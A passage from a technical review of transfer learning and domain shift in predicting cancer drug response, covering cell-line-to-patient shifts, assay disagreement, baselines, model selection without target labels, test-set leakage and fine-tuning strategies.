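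Weak tests make the estimate imprecise, since the calculation divides sampling error in the share of positives by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With 27 target patients, the standard error of the estimated response rate is 0.14, which makes an estimate of 0.10 nearly useless. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.02, but it would be 0.08 if sensitivity and specificity were only 0.6.

Lipton and colleagues defend the label-shift assumption for diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. During a pneumonia outbreak more people are ill, but the illness looks the same on an X-ray. To check the direction of cause, Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image before it was labeled could have changed the label. Editing a scan would change the outline a radiologist draws on it, but not the result of a biopsy. The label-shift assumption therefore suits biopsy results but not drawn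 outlines.

Drug response doesn't fit either pattern neatly, since the state of the tumour before treatment affects both the expression profile and the response. Label shift holds exactly when someone selects patients by outcome alone, for example by collecting equal numbers of responders and non-responders from a population where a tenth respond. Assuming label shift is much riskier when the response rate is lower because patients are sicker, since their tumours may also have different expression profiles.

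### The same cells, a different response

The clearest laboratory case of concept shift comes from Straussman and colleagues (2012). According to *New Insights into the Tumor Microenvironment Utilizing Protein Array Technology*, they grew 45 human cancer cell lines either alone or with 23 lines of stromal cells, the supporting cells that surround a tumour, and treated them with 35 drugs. Stromal cells made cancer cells resistant. *Registered report* (Blum, LaBarge and colleagues, 2014) describes the key follow-up experiments and a plan to replicate them. Melanoma cells with a BRAF mutation normally stop growing when treated with a BRAF inhibitor, but they kept growing when Straussman's team added culture medium taken from fibroblasts, a type of stromal cell. The protective ingredient was a protein called HGF. Adding HGF by itself also protected the cells, and blocking its receptor reduced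 the protection.

A model whose input is the cells' expression profile before treatment gets the same input with and without the fibroblasts, so it makes the same prediction in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

The evidence from patients is mixed. Straussman and colleagues found that melanoma patients with more HGF in their tumours responded less well. A replication by another group found no significant link, though its confidence interval overlapped substantially with the original study's. A study of HGF in patients' blood supported the link. *The importance of being CAFs (in cancer resistance to targeted therapies)*, a review, reports that HGF also protects cell lines from breast, kidney, liver and tongue tumours against drugs that inhibit EGFR.

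Whether this counts as concept shift depends on the model's inputs. If they included the HGF around the cells, the relation between inputs and response might be the same in a dish and in a patient, and the difference would be a covariate shift. But including HGF wouldn't help a model trained only on cancer cells grown alone, because its training data would have no examples of cells surrounded by HGF from fibroblasts.

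### How cell lines differ from tumours

Moving from cell lines to patients involves all three kinds of shift. *Computational estimation of quality and clinical relevance of cancer cell lines* (Trastulla, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2022) reviews the differences between the two.

Cell-line collections have a different mix of cancers from the patient population. Aggressive and metastatic tumours are easier to grow in a dish, so the collections contain too many of them. Rare cancers make up a quarter of diagnoses, but most have no representative cell line. In two large panels, about 92% of the lines have European or East Asian ancestry. Gene expression also differs. Metabolic genes are more active in cell lines, while genes for cell adhesion and immune response are more active in tumours, partly because tumour samples include immune and stromal cells.

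Cell lines are also more sensitive than solid tumours to cytotoxic drugs, which kill dividing cells, possibly because cell lines divide faster and lack surrounding tissue. Outcome frequencies therefore differ between the two. Finally, the relation between gene activity and drug response can reverse. In breast cancer cell lines, high activity of the growth-factor receptor gene IGF1R was associated with resistance to tamoxifen, but in patients it was associated with sensitivity. A model that learned this marker from cell lines would rank patients in reverse order.

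Trastulla and colleagues cite a comparison of over 11,000 tumours with more than 1,000 cell lines, which shows roughly how much of the target (tumours) the source (cell lines) covers. Every recurrent change in gene copy number across the tumours occurred in at least one cell line, but only 64% of the cancer genes mutated in the tumours were also mutated in a cell line.

### What patients without outcomes can reveal

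Expression profiles from target patients show how common each input is, even without outcomes, but in general they can't show why. Suppose the test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 came from a source where half the patients respond, and 26% of target patients test positive. At least three explanations fit these numbers.

| Explanation | Response rate in the target | Responders among positive tests | Responders among negative tests |
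|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Covariate shift | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One of many possible concept shifts | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

In the last row the response rate is still one half, but the test now detects only 32% of responders. A modeller who assumed label shift would wrongly conclude that the rate had dropped to 10%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary model's accuracy on the target cannot be calculated, even with perfect knowledge of the source and of the target's inputs, unless an assumption about the shift determines the target's P(Y | X). In one of their examples, the same inputs are consistent with both covariate shift and label shift, but a model's error differs between the two. Any method that estimates the error correctly under one assumption is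 therefore wrong under the other.

Measuring thousands of genes instead of running one test helps a little in telling label shift from covariate shift. Under label shift, the distribution of target profiles must be a mixture of the source's responder and non-responder distributions, so a target distribution that no such mixture can match rules out label shift. Covariate shift allows any distribution over the inputs that the source covers, so unlabelled profiles can never rule it out in this way.

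Concept shift cannot be detected from unlabelled target data if the inputs have the same distribution in the source and the target, however many patients there are. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) illustrates this with two datasets that differ only in how the points are labelled.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless built a method, Average Thresholded Confidence, which estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence. It picks a confidence threshold so that the share of source samples below it equals the model's error rate on the source, then uses the share of target samples below the same threshold as the estimated target error. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But if fibroblasts protect a patient's melanoma cells without changing the expression profile, the model's confidence and the estimated accuracy stay the same.

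A few known outcomes can be enough to choose between two very different estimates of the response rate. If 80% of positive patients respond, the chance that at most four out of ten do is under 1%. If 31% respond, that chance is about 83%.

### When the outcome is measured differently

Laboratories also measure the outcome in different ways. The CTRPv2, GDSCv2 and GDSCv1 screens all use assays that don't count living cells directly. CTRPv2 and GDSCv2 use CellTiter-Glo, which measures ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. GDSCv1 uses Syto60, a dye that binds to DNA and RNA, or resazurin, a compound that living cells convert chemically.

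The consequences depend on the drug. *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner et al., 2019) compared the ATP assay with counting cells under a microscope. It scored each drug's maximum effect on a scale where 1 is normal growth, 0 is no growth and negative values are cell death. The two methods differed by 0.03 for neratinib and 0.24 for alpelisib, but by 0.57 for palbociclib and 0.61 for etoposide. ATP is a poor substitute for a count when a drug changes the size or metabolism of the surviving cells. This error also varies with the cell line, so subtracting a constant for each drug would not fully remove it.

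These differences are a form of concept shift, because the same cells with the same profile get a different label. Castro and colleagues call the equivalent problem in imaging "annotation shift". They see no clear solution without relabelling some of the data or making assumptions about the cause.

The mismatch is greater between cell lines and patients, since an IC50 and a RECIST category aren't the same kind of quantity. Doses also differ (*A multi-task domain-adapted model to predict chemotherapy response from mutations*). Kowald and colleagues describe a method called AITL that handles the two outcomes separately through multi-task learning and uses another technique to align gene expression between cell lines and patients. *Feature selection translates drug response predictors from cell lines to patients* instead keeps only genes whose distribution among samples with a given response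 is similar in both settings, that is, genes for which label shift roughly holds. It uses the test patients' outcomes to find these genes, so it may overestimate accuracy on those patients.

### How closely laboratories agree

Niepel and colleagues also measured how far laboratories disagree when they try to do the same experiment. Five research centres tested eight drugs on MCF 10A, a non-cancerous line of breast cells. All received identical samples of the cells, drugs and medium supplements, and a detailed protocol. In the first round, their results for the GR50, a version of the IC50 that corrects for how fast the cells divide, differed by up to 200-fold.

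One centre led a series of controlled experiments to find the causes. One laboratory had used the ATP assay instead of counting cells, and another's software had counted dead cells as alive. Plates also had patches where cells grew unevenly. Genetic differences between stocks of the cell line, which the team had expected to matter, had less effect than these technical details.

After the corrections, the average standard error of a GR50 was about 1.2-fold within the lead centre and 1.4-fold across the five centres. That is a very large improvement, but the study covered one cell line and eight drugs, in closely cooperating laboratories.

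The public screens didn't have that advantage. Chen, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonization and integration of pharmacogenomics screens*, compared CTRP, both GDSC screens and PRISM. PRISM grows many cell lines together, identifies them by DNA barcodes and treats them for five days instead of three. Across the 118 drugs compared between GDSCv2 and PRISM, the rank correlation within each drug averaged 0.14 for IC50 and 0.29 for AUC. When they pooled all drugs and cell lines and computed AUC over the same dose range in every screen, the correlation between pairs of screens averaged 0.63. They attribute the higher figure to noise averaging out over more observations. Much of it probably comes from differences in potency between drugs, which also raise pooled scores for models.

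Ianevski, Nader and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial artifact detection improves the reproducibility of drug screening experiments*, compared the two GDSC screens, which come from the same project. The correlation between the screens was 0.66 over 41,762 matching pairs of drug and cell line. The correlation rose to 0.76 when they kept only the best plates, judged partly by how smoothly the measurements in the drug wells followed a dose-response curve, but the rank correlation rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

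These figures limit what any model can achieve. Suppose two screens measure the same true sensitivity with equal, independent errors. If their results correlate at r, even a model that knew the true values would correlate at only √r with either screen, or about 0.54 for a within-drug correlation of 0.29. A model can exceed this limit on the screen it was trained on by learning that screen's systematic errors, but these won't carry over to another laboratory.

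### Two shifts at once

Real targets rarely differ from the source in only one way. Suppose that half of the cancers in the source are positive on the same test, and that 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives respond. In the target, vulnerable profiles are rarer, so only 26% test positive. The tissue around the tumour also protects half of the cancers that would otherwise respond, so 40% of the positives and 10% of the negatives respond. The overall response rate is 0.18, but the label-shift formula would give 0.10 and assuming covariate shift would give 0.36.

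The test still has some value, because positives respond four times as often as negatives, just as they did in the source. But this holds only if the tissue protects the same fraction of would-be responders in both groups. If it protected three-quarters of them among the positives and none among the negatives, 20% of both groups would respond and the test would be useless. In either case, 26% of tests would be positive.

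In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) show that unlabelled data can sometimes reveal how inputs and outcomes have shifted together. They assume that the outcome and a few of the inputs shift, while the distribution of the remaining inputs, given the outcome and the shifted inputs, stays the same. If those remaining inputs differ enough between outcomes, only one target distribution fits the data. The guarantee fails if more than half of the inputs may shift. On real datasets, their method cut the error in estimating a model's performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

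The melanoma case falls outside this guarantee because their method estimates the target by reweighting source samples, and no weighting of cancer cells grown alone can represent cells surrounded by fibroblasts. A modeller who suspected this problem would still need patient outcomes to measure it. Distinguishing a 40% response rate among positives from the 31% expected under label shift takes about 200 positive patients with known outcomes.

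## What counts as a gain from transfer

A modeller with outcomes from enough target patients can measure whether a transfer method helped, but the answer depends on the alternative. An adapted network may beat the same network trained on cell lines alone and still lose to a table of response rates by cancer type. The gain from transfer is the amount by which a method's target error falls below that of the best model the modeller could have built without the transfer step:

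gain = min_b err_T(b) − err_T(m)

Here m is the transfer method, err_T is the error on target patients whose outcomes the model has not seen, and b runs over the simpler models in the table below. The transfer step is the alignment, fine-tuning or other procedure under test.

### The models to beat

| Simpler model | What it does | What losing to it means |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | Predicts the average outcome for the drug, cancer type or cell line | The method may have learned only which group a sample belongs to |
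| Source-only | Applies the source model unchanged | The adaptation did harm |
| Target-only | Learns from the labelled target samples alone | The source data did harm |
| Simple pooling | Trains one ordinary model on all the labelled samples, source and target together | The extra data helped, if anything did, and the special method did not |
| Tuned tree ensemble | Fits a random forest or gradient boosting with carefully chosen settings | The method was a poor choice of model to begin with |

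Averaging scores by cancer type is especially important for adapted models. Blood-cancer cell lines respond to many chemotherapy drugs more often than solid-tumour lines do. *Training Strategy Optimization to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Pan-Cancer Drug Response Prediction* shows that adaptation models trained on such data mainly learn to tell cancer types apart, so they score well over all cancers together but poorly within a single type. If 40 of 50 patients with one cancer respond and 10 of 50 with another, a model that uses only cancer type gets an AUROC of 0.80, although it cannot rank two patients with the same cancer.

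Which average is hardest to beat depends on how predictions are scored. Cell-line averages explained only 6% of the pooled variation in CTRPv2, where drug potency dominates. Heo (2026), in *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, instead measured correlation within each drug. Predicting a new drug's effect on a cell line from that line's average response to other drugs gave a correlation of 0.645. The two GDSC screens have a correlation of only 0.754 on nine drugs, so there is little room to improve on that average.

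Simple pooling is a baseline that is easy to overlook. The method in *Tissue-guided LASSO for prediction of clinical drug response using preclinical samples* fits a linear model to cell lines from every tissue except the target tissue, and uses the target tissue's lines only to choose how strongly to penalise the model. *Tissue-aware elastic net decomposition reveals shared and lineage-specific drug response biomarkers* (Strauch, Azinfar and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with an ordinary penalised regression on all tissues together. Over 265 drugs, the tissue-guided method's squared error was on average 13.8% higher than the pooled regression's.

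The paper's method, which adds tissue-specific terms to a shared model, had a 4.95% lower error than the ordinary regression. However, its settings were selected from 72 combinations for each drug, compared with 12 for the ordinary regression. Both sets of settings appear to have been selected to minimise the same cross-validated error that the paper reports, so part of the 4.95% may come from the larger search.

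Comparisons with tree ensembles raise similar doubts. Overbeek, Partin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Reusability of Deep Learning-Based Monotherapy Drug Response Prediction Models*, note that most papers compare a new network with conventional models left at their default settings. In DrEval, Bernett and colleagues found that no network beat a tuned random forest on unseen cell lines, though DrEval does not yet cover transfer methods.

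### When transfer does harm

Suppose a modeller has cell-line data and 300 patients with known outcomes, and tests three models on 100 further patients.

| Model | What it learns from | Wrong predictions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | Cell lines | 40 |
| Adapted | Cell lines, and the 300 patients' expression profiles without outcomes | 34 |
| Target-only | The 300 patients' profiles and outcomes | 30 |

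The adapted model makes six fewer mistakes than the source-only model, so a paper that reported only this comparison would show an improvement. But it makes four more than the target-only model, so this modeller should ignore the cell lines. If nobody had recorded the 300 outcomes, the modeller could not train the target-only model, and the adapted model's improvement over the source-only model would be a real gain.

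Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, proposed a formal definition of negative transfer. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) gives a definition of this kind as

ε_T(θ(S, T)) > ε_T(θ(∅, T))

where θ is a learning algorithm, S and T are the source and target data, ∅ means no source data, and ε_T is the target error. Without labelled target data, the right-hand side is the error of a random guess, which even a bad transfer method usually beats, so negative transfer almost never occurs under this definition. It therefore misses adaptation that makes a source-only model worse, which also counts as negative transfer here.

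*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* averaged three classifiers of pancreatic cancer subtypes, trained on one cohort, and tested them on TCGA patients. The AUROC was 0.961 when the only adjustment was to put each gene on a common scale within each cohort. It fell to 0.918 after CORAL, a method that matches how genes vary together in the two cohorts, and to 0.870 after ComBat, a standard correction for differences between laboratories. The paper attributes the drop to both methods removing some of the differences between subtypes along with the technical ones.

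Adding source data can also make predictions worse, even without any adaptation. When Heo trained on drugs of every kind, the average within-drug correlation was 0.425 for unseen EGFR inhibitors. Training only on other EGFR inhibitors raised it to 0.799. The test drugs were new but the cell lines were not, so the model could partly rely on how each line had responded to similar drugs, and the result may not carry over to new patients.

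*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviews about fifty methods for reducing negative transfer, but a modeller needs some outcomes from the target domain to confirm that any of them has worked.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Most adaptation methods minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_class + λ L_align

L_class is the prediction error on labelled source data, L_align measures how different the source and target representations are, and λ sets the weight given to L_align. The modeller has to choose λ and decide when to stop training. In ordinary machine learning, the modeller would make both choices using validation samples with known outcomes from the target population, but unsupervised adaptation has no such samples.

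Source validation samples are a poor substitute for labelled target samples when tuning alignment weights. As *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (2018) points out, unlabelled target data do not improve accuracy on the source, so tuning there will most likely set the weights to zero.

Choosing a model version by its results on the target patients inflates its measured accuracy on those patients. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 0.60 on the target, and their errors are independent. On 27 patients, the best of the 20 will score about 0.77 on average. Versions of one network make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still favours the method with more versions to choose from.

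Some drug response models have been selected using their test data. PASO, a network for predicting responses to unseen drugs, had a published correlation of 0.745, while most results for this task fall between 0.45 and 0.55. Heo read its code and found that it kept the checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) that scored best on the test set. Two other well-known models, DeepCDR and DrugCell, were selected the same way.

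Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed the importance of the choice for models that get no target data at all. They built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, none of them medical, that each contain several domains. They hid one domain at a time, trained nine algorithms on the rest with 20 random settings each, and chose among the settings in three ways:

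- by accuracy on held-out samples from the training domains;
- by accuracy on each training domain in turn, after training on the others;
- by accuracy on the hidden domain itself, with only 20 looks allowed.

Choosing a method's settings with data from the test domain is called an oracle, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. They ran their study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training on the pooled domains performed as well as the best specialised methods. On PACS, which mixes photographs with drawings of the same kinds of object, it reached 85.7% accuracy, against 84.5% for the best earlier published result. Part of that improvement came from using a larger network than most earlier papers, so some published gains had been measured against weak baselines. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm without a rule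 for choosing its settings is incomplete.

More recently, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on medical images in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* They trained over 80,000 models with ten adaptation algorithms, for eleven transfers between sets of brain scans, chest X-rays or retinal images, and compared 13 criteria for choosing a model without target labels. The table uses their results for detecting Alzheimer's disease when moving from one phase of a large US brain-imaging study to the next. DANN is an adversarial method. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, in percent.

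| Data used to choose the checkpoint | Source-only | DANN | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels for both | 88.2 | 90.0 | 1.8 |
| Source validation data for both | 81.2 | 81.8 | 0.6 |
| Source data for source-only, target labels for DANN | 81.2 | 90.0 | 8.8 |

Almost all of the 8.8 points in the last row come from unequal treatment of the two models. The gains in the other rows are smaller than the standard deviations across repeated splits of the data, which were 2 to 6 points. Even when both models had target labels, DANN scored below the target-only model's 90.9.

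Across the eleven transfers, the best label-free criterion for each chose a model 6.4 points less accurate, on average, than the oracle's choice. The loss would be larger in real use, because Xiong and colleagues needed target labels to know which criterion was best. The criteria were also erratic. On the same pair of retinal datasets, one criterion's ranking of checkpoints had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the correct ranking for one algorithm and −0.42 for another. However, the oracle's scores are inflated because they come from the same data used to choose the checkpoint. For the Alzheimer's transfer, the oracle chose the best of 1,350 checkpoints on roughly 80 scans.

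One of the 13 criteria is Deep Embedded Validation, which You, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. It averages the errors on source validation samples, weighting each sample by how much its representation resembles the target's. This corrects for covariate shift, so it fails if the relation between input and outcome has changed.

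A newer approach uses agreement between models. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026), Xiong, Gallée and colleagues used each criterion to pick one checkpoint from every algorithm. They averaged these checkpoints' predictions for each unlabelled scan and chose the checkpoint that agreed best with this consensus. Across seven transfers, the method's average gap to the oracle was 6.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the best single criterion. The consensus can still be wrong if the checkpoints make the same mistake.

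Another option is to use a few labels to choose the checkpoint. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, choosing the checkpoint that did best on 25 labelled brain scans, or on 5% of the other image sets, gave an average of 79.5%, against 78.2% for the best label-free criterion. With only five scans, or 1%, the average was 74.8%. The labelled scans came from the test set, which may have inflated these results slightly.

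### Test patients in the training data

Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model before the test. Strauch and colleagues cite an audit that confirmed leakage in 23 of 32 published drug response methods. Common causes include using the test score to decide when to stop training and choosing genes by their relation to the outcome before splitting the data.

A further problem in adaptation studies is that a modeller may align cell lines with the same patients later used for testing. Kuang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TMEDRP*, aligned 1,517 cell lines with 9,808 TCGA tumours, then tested their model on 1,186 patient records covering nine drugs. They call the design transductive, meaning the model can learn from the test patients' profiles but not their outcomes. They used accuracy on cell lines to decide when to stop training, and used no patient outcomes in training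 or tuning.

Using test inputs this way is legitimate if the modeller would also have them in real use. A hospital with profiles from 200 patients awaiting treatment could align the model with those profiles before predicting the patients' responses. The result applies to patients whose profiles were used in the alignment. It is weak evidence about a patient who arrives next month, unless the hospital repeats the alignment. To support a claim about new patients, researchers should align with one group and test on another. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classifies any use of unlabelled target samples as domain adaptation, so researchers should not present the result as domain generalisation.

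The comparison models should have the same access to the test patients' data as the transfer model. In the pancreatic study, rescaling each gene within the cohort used the test patients' profiles, and that simple step outperformed the more elaborate alignments.

A patient who appears on both sides of a split is a more serious problem. Patients can have several records, as in the TCGA data described earlier. If a modeller splits by pair, the same tumour profile can appear in training with one drug and in testing with another. A patient whose cancer grew during the first treatment may be more likely to get worse during the second, so a model can score well by recognising the tumour. Splitting by patient prevents this, and *PerturbRx* does so both when choosing settings and when testing. Datasets with different names can also share people. When someone took part in more than one phase of the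 Alzheimer's study, Xiong and colleagues kept that person in only one of the datasets.

### How little a small test set can show

An AUROC from 10 responders and 10 non-responders is computed from 100 responder/non-responder pairs. Each patient appears in ten of those pairs, so one unusual patient can move the AUROC by as much as 0.10.

The Hanley-McNeil formula estimates the standard error from the AUROC, A, and the numbers of responders, n₁, and non-responders, n₀:

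SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random responders both rank above one non-responder, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one responder ranks above two non-responders. For A = 0.70 and ten patients in each group, Q₁ is 0.538, Q₂ is 0.576 and A² is 0.49, so

SE² = [0.21 + 9 × 0.048 + 9 × 0.086] / 100 = 0.0142

The standard error is 0.119, so the 95% interval is 0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.119, or about 0.47 to 0.93. The model could be nearly perfect or no better than guessing. With 100 patients in each group, the interval would be 0.63 to 0.77.

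The number of cases with the rarer outcome limits precision most. Drugs in the main xenograft collection average 4 responders among 31 animals. With those numbers, an AUROC of 0.70 has an interval of about 0.40 to 1.00, which is wider than for the 20 patients.

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it needs its own interval. Suppose the source-only model scores 0.62 on the same 20 patients, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 because the patients are the same. The gain of 0.08 then has an interval of about −0.16 to 0.32. For the interval to exclude zero, the test set would need about 90 responders and 90 non-responders, which is more than most single drugs have in TCGA.

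These intervals reflect only variation from the choice of test patients. Results also vary with the random starting point of training and with the cohorts. In *Domain adaptive uplift modeling across heterogeneous mental health cohorts*, models ranked patients by predicted treatment benefit. The best adversarial methods averaged 0.83 on held-out cohorts, compared with 0.68 for the unadapted model, but the standard errors were 0.6 to 0.75. Over repeated runs, DANN had a median advantage of 0.06, with an interval that included zero.

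### Checklist for a reported gain

1. Did the researchers test group averages, a source-only model, simple pooling and a tuned tree ensemble, plus a target-only model if they had target labels?
2. Did every model get a similar amount of tuning, on the same kind of data?
3. Did anyone use target outcomes to choose settings or to stop training?
4. Did the alignment include the test patients, and if so, is the claim limited to patients whose profiles the modeller already has?
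5. Is each patient on only one side of the split?
6. Does the gain hold within single drugs and single cancer types?
7. How many responders and non-responders are in the test set, and does the interval for the difference exclude zero?

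## Pre-training and fine-tuning

The most direct way to use a few labelled patients is to fine-tune a model on them after pre-training it on cell lines. Because the patients' outcomes are known, fine-tuning can correct a concept shift, which cannot be detected from expression profiles alone. However, each patient used for fine-tuning leaves one fewer for testing.

### What carries over

The encoder, E, is the part of a network that turns an input x into its representation h, and the head, H, is the last layer or two:

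h = E(x), r = H(h)

1. Pre-training fits the encoder, and often a head as well, to the plentiful data.
2. The modeller copies the encoder's weights to the new task. The head carries over too if the outcome is of the same kind, such as AUC in two cell-line screens. If the outcome changes, say from AUC to a yes-or-no response in patients, a new head with random weights replaces the old one.
3. Fine-tuning continues training on the target's outcomes. The modeller can freeze some layers, which means leaving their weights unchanged, and usually stops early, before the other weights have moved far from their starting values.

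Supervised pre-training uses drug responses measured in a large screen. The network learns which gene expression patterns are associated with sensitivity, but it also learns the screen's dose range and average response to each drug.

Self-supervised pre-training needs no outcomes. A common form is the autoencoder, which compresses a profile into a short representation and then rebuilds the profile from it with a second network, the decoder D. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt profile:

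‖x − D(E(x))‖²

An autoencoder can be pre-trained on tumours with no recorded drug response. *PAIRWISE*, a model for drug combinations, pre-trains on 1,463 cell lines and 9,093 TCGA tumours. However, an autoencoder keeps whatever explains most of the variation between profiles, such as the tissue a cancer came from, and may drop a weaker signal that determines response.

Foundation models apply the same idea to much larger and more varied datasets, so that one model can serve many tasks. *scDrugMap* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares eight foundation models trained on single-cell profiles, each of which records the gene expression of one cell. One of them, scFoundation, has over 100 million parameters and was trained on over 50 million cells. Chemical foundation models are trained on millions of molecular structures, often written as text strings.

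### How many layers to retrain

The most cautious way to fine-tune a model is to freeze the whole encoder and fit only the last layer, while the other extreme is to retrain every layer. According to the review *Single-cell foundation models*, modellers commonly freeze several layers and update the rest, using anywhere from hundreds to millions of cells.

Even training only the last layer is difficult with few patients. If the representation has 768 numbers, the last layer has 769 weights, compared with millions in the encoder. Data from 27 patients is far too little to determine those 769 weights without a strong penalty on large ones.

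Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) gave another reason for caution in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They showed that full fine-tuning can damage a representation that was good to begin with. A small example shows how. Suppose pre-training has found a useful representation, the summed activity of two genes, and that response in patients really equals x₁ + x₂. The model predicts

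r = v (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Pre-training set w₁ = w₂ = 1, and the new last-layer weight v starts at 0.5. Gene 2 is silent (x₂ = 0) in all the patients available for fine-tuning, so their data contain no information about w₂.

Retraining only the last layer raises v to 1, which makes the model correct for every patient. If the modeller retrains everything, v and w₁ change together until their product is 1. Gradient descent with small steps ends at v = 0.83 and w₁ = 1.20, while w₂ stays at 1. The prediction is then x₁ + 0.83x₂, which is correct for the fine-tuning patients but understates gene 2's contribution by 17% in any later patient whose gene 2 is active.

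Kumar and colleagues recommend fitting the last layer first and then retraining all the layers. In the example, the last-layer weight v reaches 1 in the first stage, so no error remains to change the other weights in the second. They compared the methods on ten image datasets, none of them medical. Full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than retraining only the last layer on test images like those used for fine-tuning, but 7 points less accurate on images from a shifted distribution. The two-stage method was more accurate than full fine-tuning on both, by 1 point on the unshifted images and 10 points on the shifted ones.

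This argument depends on the pre-trained representation suiting the target. The gene IGF1R, described earlier, predicts resistance to tamoxifen in breast cancer cell lines but sensitivity in patients. Retraining only the last layer can reverse the sign of a whole component of the representation. But if the encoder has merged IGF1R with genes whose effects are the same in cell lines and patients, only retraining the encoder can separate them.

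Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + AB

With rank 8, the setting Wang and colleagues used, a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 gets 16,384 trainable numbers in place of 1,048,576.

Wang and colleagues compared frozen encoders with LoRA for predicting whether single cancer cells are sensitive to a drug. They scored models by F1, which combines precision (the share of cells predicted to be sensitive that actually are) and recall (the share of sensitive cells found). When training and test cells came from the same studies, LoRA generally did better, although scFoundation's score on cell lines fell from 0.971 with a frozen encoder to 0.947 with LoRA. When the test cells came from other studies, the two strategies scored about the same for most models. Kumar's argument predicts this kind of pattern, since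 retraining the encoder helps most on data that resemble the fine-tuning data, but the effect was much weaker than in the images.

### Ensemble transfer between cell-line screens

In *Ensemble transfer learning for the prediction of anti-cancer drug response*, Zhu, Brettin and colleagues (2020) tested supervised pre-training on cell lines. They used CTRP and GDSC as sources and the much smaller CCLE and gCSI as targets. To imitate scarce data, they trained on 10% of each target screen, used another 10% to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 80%.

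They trained ten models on the source data, fine-tuned each on the target data, and averaged the predictions. Their neural networks had seven hidden layers, of which they froze the first two and retrained the other five. Freezing four gave worse results. They also used LightGBM (called LGBM in the IMPROVE benchmark) and fine-tuned it by adding trees fitted to the target data. The main baseline averaged the predictions of ten models trained only on the target data.

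The experiment covered three uses of a model. In each, the source data excluded every pair of drug and cell line that also occurs in the target data. For a new patient, the source also excluded all the target's cell lines, and for a new drug, it excluded all the target's drugs. The table gives the root mean squared error in predicting AUC for the network that did best in most tests, with CTRP as the source.

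| Use | CCLE, target-only | CCLE, transferred | gCSI, target-only | gCSI, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drug, another cancer | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.111 | 0.096 |
| Existing drug, new patient | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.109 |
| New drug | 0.205 | 0.155 | 0.299 | 0.215 |

Across all models, sources and targets, transfer had a lower error than the averaged target-only models in 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception was a network transferred from GDSC to CCLE in the new-patient setting.

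The gain is smallest for new patients, at 3% on CCLE and 8% on gCSI. Even a tenth of CCLE has roughly 40 measurements for each of its 24 drugs, enough for a target-only model to learn the drugs' average potencies. The gain is largest for new drugs because the target-only models trained on at most three drugs. On CCLE, their predictions had a correlation of 0.09 with the measured values, compared with 0.47 for the transferred network. The source data in that test could include the target's cell lines, so some of the improvement may come from learning which cell lines are sensitive to most drugs.

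Zhu and colleagues compared their transfer models with target-only models but not with a source-only model, so their results do not show how much of the benefit came from the source data and how much from fine-tuning. For new drugs, the models trained on CTRP might have done as well without fine-tuning on three drugs. Averaging several models also mattered, because for existing drugs a single fine-tuned model was sometimes no better than a target-only one.

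Dhruba, Rahman and colleagues (2018) included both baselines in an earlier study, *Application of transfer learning for cancer drug sensitivity prediction*. They predicted AUC in GDSC for one drug at a time, using 50 labelled GDSC cell lines and all the CCLE data. They fitted curves that convert one database's values into the other's, rather than fine-tuning a network.

| Drug | Target-only correlation | Source-only correlation | Correlation after mapping |
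|---|---|---|---|
| Nilotinib | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Nutlin-3 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| PD-0332991 (palbociclib) | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Which baseline did better depended on the drug. For nilotinib, the source-only model ranked the cell lines much better than the target-only model but had a slightly larger error (0.132 against 0.124 on a normalised scale), presumably because the two screens' AUC scales differ. Fifty labelled samples are enough to correct a difference in scale. The correlations are somewhat inflated because the CCLE data included the cell lines in the GDSC test set.

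### From bulk to single-cell profiles

Most cell-line screens come with bulk expression profiles, which average over many cells. A tumour can contain several groups of similar cells, called clones, and the average can hide a small drug-resistant clone. Single-cell profiles show the clones separately, but few samples have both a single-cell profile and a known drug response.

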